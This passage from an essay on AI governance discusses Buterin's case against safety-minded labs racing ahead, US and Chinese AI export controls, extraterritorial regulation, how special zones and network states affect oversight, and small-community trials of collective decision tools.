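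In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), Buterin argues against the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under this proposal, employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign at once and explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls Plan C. In Buterin's summary of that plan, the companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

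Buterin objects that anyone could reason this way. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because every laboratory can tell itself that it is the responsible one. In the ten-jurisdiction model, if all ten governments exempt themselves because they trust their own judgement, each ends up with −7.

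SURA also complicates Hirschman's fear that an institution loses its best critics first. Under SURA, critics leave in order to speak to governments, which can bind the company they left. The company still loses them, which is Alexander's worry. Resigning without a public explanation, as when an engineer quietly moves from a laboratory to a pop-up city, would have the drawbacks of exit with few of the benefits.

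Buterin's followers seem to share his preference for limits that apply to everyone. In 2023 he ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or everyone wait ten years longer for it. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. Nielsen points out that people who follow a co-founder of Ethereum are bound to distrust central control, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. They are better evidence of opinion among d/acc supporters, who appear willing to accept a long delay if it applies to everyone.

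Buterin's support for public AI models is in tension with his proposals for governing AI. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that he wants public access to models, widely spread defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Published weights take power away from the leading laboratories, which is why he sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. They also make it easier for AI to leave every jurisdiction at once. Neither a court nor a pause on industrial chips can do much about a capable model once it is running on a million private computers, so every advance in public models shortens the time for which his two proposals would work. He calls both temporary and expects defences against hacking, disease and manipulation to replace them. He differs from people who would restrict publication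 mainly over whether those defences will be ready in time.

### Rules that already follow AI abroad

Governments can still act when a company leaves. *AI regulation*, a law article on competition between regulators, describes the contest between governments and companies as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct at home that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then comply or try to evade the rules through regulatory arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules beyond its own territory. Companies may respond by quitting the market.

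The United States and China have both reached the last step, though mostly for reasons of national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Moving customers or servers to a zone abroad would not get around such an order, because the export itself needs permission. American export law also applies to American-made chips when a buyer resells them to a third country, so a zone that wanted a large cluster would probably still have to deal with the US government.

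China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would restrict deploying certain models overseas but would let people abroad use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the list is final, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. Under this draft, a Chinese laboratory couldn't freely install a restricted model on Próspera's servers, but a Próspera resident could use it through a browser or download any model the laboratory had already published.

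The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Together, controls on what leaves one country and controls on what enters another cover many cases. They do not cover someone in a zone using a public model on people in the same zone, where the harm is mostly local.

The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) argues against laws that reach this far. It says that American states infringe the freedom of non-residents and slow innovation when their AI rules affect people in other states. It prefers private standards, because customers can "vote with their dollar" for the companies with the best ones. That works for a buyer choosing between chatbots, but it doesn't protect the hospital in the example, which never bought anything from the company whose model attacked it. People outside a state have a fair complaint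 when they live under its rules without a vote on them, and so do people who suffer because another place chose to have no rules. With AI that crosses borders, one of these complaints is unavoidable.

### Which kinds of exit weaken oversight

Pop-up cities and permanent hubs barely change the governance of AI, since their host countries' ordinary laws still apply. Network School's new campus in Kazakhstan is a partner of the government's AI ministry.

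A zone like Próspera weakens oversight of the products people sell there, and could weaken it further if AI deployers register there to avoid lawsuits. Host countries can limit this by not letting zones replace national AI liability laws. Próspera would lose little, since its clinics and tower don't depend on having separate AI liability rules.

Freedom cities could do more damage, because Bell's draft would exempt them from the host state's AI rules in a country that has the chips, electricity and laboratories. A sizeable country that offered data centres cheap electricity and no AI law could do the same. Neither is much like 200 people in a resort, although the advocates of both may talk about competition between jurisdictions.

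A fully recognised network state would be a new kind of problem, since a sovereign can refuse to sign a treaty. Recognition is the last step in Srinivasan's plan, and no project has come close to achieving it. For now, publishing the weights of a powerful model does more than any settlement to put AI beyond the reach of governments, and the publisher can do it without relocating.

### Testing tools for deciding about AI

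Small communities might also help govern AI by testing ways for people to make decisions about it together. Siddarth's Collective Intelligence Project argues that societies keep giving up either progress, safety or public participation when they deal with powerful technology. It wants better methods of finding out what people value, and institutions that act on the answer. Its early plans included a citizens' assembly on when companies should release language models, experiments in using language models to aid public debate, and a system of liquid democracy for deciding how social media recommends posts.

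Buterin expects tribes to suit such experiments better than blockchain organisations do, because tribes have more varied needs. A pop-up city could test his hope that AI will spare voters from reading everything. If AI assistants predicted how each of 200 residents would vote on twenty house questions over a month, and the residents then voted without seeing the predictions, the 4,000 comparisons would be enough to show how often the assistants were wrong and whether they failed on particular kinds of people or questions. As with Zupass, the residents' being unusual would matter less, though the error rate could differ elsewhere.

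A permanent hub could test part of Buterin's proposed pause on a rack of its own servers by requiring weekly signatures from three outside organisations for a year. It would learn how often signatures arrive late, what happens when somebody loses a key, and how soon residents try to bypass the lock. Próspera, which writes its own civil law, could make the owners of hijacked devices liable and see whether they patch their machines sooner.

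None of these trials would settle what the rules on AI should be. A tool that works among friendly residents who chose to come may fail once lobbyists have billions at stake. Taiwan's use of pol.is is the better model in this respect, because legislation there drew on its results. A pop-up city could use the same tool, but it has no legislature to send the results to.
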